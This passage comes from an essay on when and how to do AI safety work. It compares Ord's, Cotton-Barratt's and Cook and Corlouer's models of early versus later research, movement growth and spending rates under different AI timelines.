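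Famous cases are also a poor sample. Grace studied Szilárd and Asilomar because people already cited them as successes, and both looked less impressive after she examined them. AI Impacts found its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and offering a bounty. These methods would miss a committee that worked for years on a danger everyone has since forgotten. Ord similarly warns that his list of people who changed the development of the atomic bomb leans towards those who turned out to have large effects, so it can't show how much influence a concerned scientist should expect to have.

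The hardest thing to know is what people would have achieved if they had started later. Independent discoveries give some idea. Three other physicists took about a week to catch up with Szilárd, so his years of private thought gained very little. The centrifuge case suggests the opposite, because two wartime projects failed to find a workable design that needed only minor changes. Most ideas in AI safety have no such comparison, because the researchers who might have discovered them independently in 2023 had already read about them.

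## How much work to do early, and which kinds

The asymmetry argument doesn't determine how many people should have started on AI safety in 2015, or whether they should have proved theorems, trained students or raised money. If twice as many had started then, the field would have more senior researchers today. But the condition *p·d·L* > *c* applies to one programme at a time, and each further programme adds less than the one before.

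In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, when to stop depends mostly on what else the money could do. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and alignment needs at most a billion researcher-years, another researcher-year is worth its $200,000 until the total reaches 27 million, as in the earlier example. The 1,100 people in the field in 2025 would need nearly 25,000 years to do that much work. But if the money would otherwise go to a health programme that saves a life for every $5,000, the limit falls to about 13,600 researcher-years, which the same people could do in 12 years. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the limit goes back up to about 11 million.

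Limits this far apart are little help in setting a budget. It is easier to say which work should come first.

### Ord's case for different work at different times

Ord's 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, came from the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford. It covers all existential risks, meaning those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but its main example is AI.

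Ord began with nearsightedness, which makes early work more likely to miss what matters most. He wrote that a researcher could be faulted for leaving so much to luck, though not for failing to foresee what would matter most. If she had waited, she would have known more and might have had better tools, so an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, other things being equal.

Other things are not equal, and Ord gave four reasons to do some work early:

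- Changing course: a movement that is training specialists for the wrong risk wastes less if it finds out this year than if it finds out in ten years.
- Building skills: someone who plans to take a degree should do so early in their career, because they will then have more years in which to use it. Organisations also gain more from becoming efficient early.
- Growth: people can invest money and recruit others. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later.
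- Serial depth: builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first.

He was least certain about serial depth. The business examples he knew of supported starting a couple of years ahead at most, not decades.

He roughly estimated that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much done early as done later, while early work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as later work. If he was comparing both with the same hour of later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of specific research that year. He had no measurements behind these figures, and offered them to show how much timing could matter.

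Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Those dates were 25 to 35 years away. He suggested that the best career advice might change over that time, from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money and political influence, because people can decide how to use them once the threat is clear.

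He allowed some exceptions. Early research might show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable enough to attract academics, or give a movement something concrete to raise money for. In each case, he valued the research for its effect on later work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good example, because it helped draw machine-learning researchers into the field.

Research and growth are harder to separate than Ord's figures suggest. An early commenter on the essay argued that interesting research attracts researchers, while a group that only talks about doing research attracts people who like talking about it. The commenter also noted that a movement may break up before it reaches the stage when it planned to do the real work.

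Ord warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its focus, change its values or collapse. The history of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that some of the people a movement attracts may also go on to build the technology its members fear, a worse possibility that Ord didn't mention.

### The same question twelve years later

In 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, featured the Global Priorities Project essay again and ran a poll asking whether, over the past decade, "we should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research". One reader who leaned slightly towards agreeing thought the community still had too little talent and power for such large problems, and that good recruiting efforts had lost people and energy several times. Another said their answer depended largely on their view that people who expect AI soon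 have too much influence on the discussion.

A poll of a community's own members is weak evidence about whether the community should be larger. Growth rates are more useful. An hour of recruiting in 2014 would be worth ten hours in 2026 if its effects grew by about 21% a year. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10% to 25% a year, which would make an hour in 2014 worth about 3 to 15 hours in 2026. Ord's factor of ten therefore looks reasonable if the people recruited in 2014 recruited others at the average rate. They may not have, because a lot of the recent growth in AI safety probably came from the success of ChatGPT.

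Ord's figure for research has also held up fairly well, as the limited use of MIRI's early mathematics suggests. But the same reasoning leads to different advice today. His median date for AI that transforms the world is now 2038, about 12 years away, compared with the 25 to 35 years he once expected. Researchers can also test their ideas on AI agents that didn't exist in 2014. Both changes make specific research less nearsighted and leave less time for growth to produce results.

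### Work aimed at AI that comes soon

In a 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt accepted most of Ord's analysis but gave two more reasons to do specific research early. Another disaster might ruin preparations for a distant risk, and, more importantly, only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. The two cases call for different work. A researcher preparing for early AI might guess what kind of machine it will be and try to make that kind safe. With more time, it may be better to look for a general solution or persuade others to enter the field. EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives a similar example from climate change. A climate catastrophe in the next decade would probably come from an unforeseen feedback, while a later one could come from the steady build-up of emissions.

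His survey of colleagues covered four ratios:

| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| How relevant today's work is to AI that comes soon ÷ how relevant it is to AI that comes later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work the later problem will receive ÷ total work the soon problem will receive | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
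| Work already done on the later problem ÷ work already done on the soon problem | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

His direct-work model, in which an extra unit of work doesn't affect how much anyone else does, multiplies the first three:

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

This is the threefold advantage for work aimed at early AI. The total for the later problem is the numerator of the third ratio because, with logarithmic returns, an extra unit adds less benefit when the total is larger.

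In his growth model, if somebody raises the total done so far by 1%, the total will still be 1% higher when people need the solution. The value of an extra unit therefore depends on how much work people have already done, and the calculation uses only the first and last ratios:

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

A result below 1 favours later AI. Relevance drops out, presumably because the work already done was as badly aimed as the extra unit.

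The two models differ on whether an extra unit of work leads to more work later. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years on a problem and will have done 10,000 by the deadline, and that each tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. In the direct-work model, one more researcher-year today raises the final total by 0.01% and the chance of success by about 0.0009 points. In the growth model, it raises the final total by 1% and the chance of success by about 0.09 points, a hundred times as much. The later problem gains more from growth because work on it has more time to grow.

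The growth model assumes that effort keeps growing exponentially until the deadline without levelling off, which Cotton-Barratt considered unrealistic and favourable to later AI.

The estimates are a bigger weakness than the formulas. Eight people from one institute estimated the first ratio after discussing it, and only five estimates went into each of the others. In the direct-work model, combining the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. In the growth model, the results range from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but these ranges are too wide to show which problem deserves more work.

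Using the median estimates, Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, so an unusually good project of one kind will often beat a typical project of the other. He also concluded that work aimed at later AI is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should design it with that in mind.

### A spending plan from 2022

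Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer's single-funder model of 2022 applied similar questions to money. Its main recommendation, to spend 5% to 35% of the capital a year in the 2020s, rests on several assumptions:

- Savings grow by 20% a year at first, and the rate gradually falls to 8.5%.
- Doubling the research budget for a year produces only 23% more research that year.
- Research loses about 3% of its value each year as AI changes, while influence loses half of its value in less than three years.
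- Influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. A dollar spent in 2022 bought 60% as much as in 2015.
- Spending doesn't change when AI arrives.

The second assumption is a strong reason not to save everything for the end. Under that assumption, $100 million a year for ten years buys about five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year, before counting interest or the loss of old research.

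Keeping a reserve can still help. In one version of the model, the funder learns that AGI is six months away and can spend a tenth of the remaining money in that time. This raised the model's measure of success by 36%. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, the increase was 56%. A funder who expected such a warning also did best by spending faster before it came.

Cook and Corlouer also built a simpler model that comes closer to Ord's question. In it, a funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use some of it up on direct work that soon goes out of date. At first, the best plan used up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if AGI was likely around 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it was likely around 2030. This supports Ord's advice to build first and do most of the direct work later. But the result largely follows from the assumption that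 the stock grows by 40% a year, slowing to 20%, which is fast enough to make using it up early unattractive.

The models have about 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The models also barely account for research funded by others. Cook and Corlouer expected this to be the models' biggest weakness, especially if AGI is a long way off.

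They also assumed steady growth rates, which did not allow for the possibility that money a donor intends to give later might disappear in the meantime. They estimated the wealth of donors in the effective altruism community at $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

At the end of that November, Cook added a version in which savings could also shrink and nearly every number was uncertain. Among plans that spend a fixed share of capital each year, the best spent 4% to 6%. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These results came from few simulations, but they are much closer to the 5% ceiling in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* than the original 35% was. A funder who is unsure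 about nearly everything should apparently spend at a moderate rate every year.

Spending has risen a great deal since then. Funders were spending at most 3% of the model's $4 billion, or $120 million a year, while Manifund's 13 funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Donors have also become richer, so they may still be giving away only a small share of their wealth.

### Planning for a range of a hundred years

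Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published. He forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, which he defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that was doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% range ran from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a one in ten chance that it takes more than a century.

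Ord argued that everybody should have a broad forecast, because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are unsure themselves. He warned policymakers not to respond to this uncertainty by picking whichever plausible date is most convenient, or by waiting until the date becomes clear, since by then there may be time only for crude measures.

He wanted governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early AI, and to give it more weight than its probability alone would justify, because it would arrive when people were least ready. He suspected that AI safety specialists already gave it too much weight, and might be betting on early AI when they should only be insuring against it.

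Ord pointed out that by 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may have caught up in making chips, and unemployment may have made voters much keener on regulation. Plans that depend on the present US government or today's leading companies could then be useless. Some projects also make sense only if there is time for them. In an interview described in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said there would be no point building a European alternative to American AI if it had to be ready in two years, but with ten years it could be the most important project.

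Slow projects include founding a research field, training students, rising through a government department and writing a book. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets people who work on these risks because they read it. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have much effect, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving by then. A new book would therefore have about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to come later.

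His other examples are also successes, including the field of AI governance, which had barely begun when he first heard of it ten years earlier and now employs hundreds of people. Many books and new fields have no such effect, so these cases show only that slow projects can achieve this much, not that they usually do.

Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could arrive first, but would still be the better choice if it otherwise did 10 or 100 times as much good. He also objected to choosing a plan to minimise regret. Someone whose project is overtaken after four years may feel like a "chump", but the decision could still have been right given what they knew.

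### How much better a slow project has to be

In a reply to Forethought's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accepted that forecasts should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on early AI. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also thought early scenarios were riskier and that people could aim their work at them more accurately. He thought work done for early AI would usually still be useful if AI came later, while in his experience work done for later AI was less useful if AI came early.

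The dispute depends on how likely AI is to arrive before a slow project pays off, and on how much a quick project gains from helping when few others can. Suppose a quick project is useful whenever AI arrives, and a slow one is useful only if AI comes after the project is finished. If AI comes late, people will have done ten times as much other work, so in Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model the quick project is ten times as valuable if AI comes early. To be the better choice, the slow project must do this many times as much good as the quick one in the case where AI comes late:

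| Chance that AI comes before the slow project pays off | If the quick project is equally valuable either way | If it is ten times as valuable when AI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 11 |

For a five-year project, Ord's forecast corresponds to the 20% row and Greenblatt's to the 50% row, although Greenblatt forecasts a different milestone, which would probably come before Ord's. A slow project that does ten times as much good is clearly worthwhile on Ord's figures but falls just short on Greenblatt's. Ord's book example leaves out the last column, though he says elsewhere in the essay that the current neglect of AI safety can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

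The same figures are useful for deciding how to divide today's researchers between early and late AI. Ord's one-in-five chance makes AI within five years a quarter as likely as AI after that. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave a similar ratio, 0.22, in 2015, but for a window four times as long. Suppose that returns are logarithmic and that work aimed at one case is useless in the other. If people will later do at least four times as much work on late AI as today's researchers can do in total, regardless of what anyone does now, then all of today's researchers should work on early AI. If the amount of later work is instead proportional to the work done on late AI today, only a fifth of today's researchers should work on early AI.

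Specific research fits the first assumption better, and recruiting or building institutions fits the second. That suggests a division of labour in which researchers who can start at once mostly prepare for early AI, while people who train others or build organisations mostly prepare for later AI. If Greenblatt is right that research aimed at early AI usually stays useful, the researchers lose little when AI comes late.

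Forethought's research note on timelines divides several kinds of work in much the same way. Detailed plans for using existing safety methods are most valuable if AI comes soon. Outreach to school pupils, support for politicians in junior offices and building a strong AI safety field in China would take longer to bring benefits. According to the note, work to prevent an AI takeover is most worthwhile in scenarios where AI is two to ten years away. The note tentatively recommends that people working to improve what happens if a takeover is avoided, for example by making a coup harder, plan for AI that is more than ten years away.

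Ord wants someone to prepare for each period when AI could plausibly arrive, but doesn't expect any one person to prepare for all of them. A researcher who can help with next year's models would keep doing so, and an official who could run a department in ten years would stay in government instead of resigning to join her. A funder who supports both can move money between them as forecasts change, but funding can't quickly provide ten years of experience if AI arrives late.
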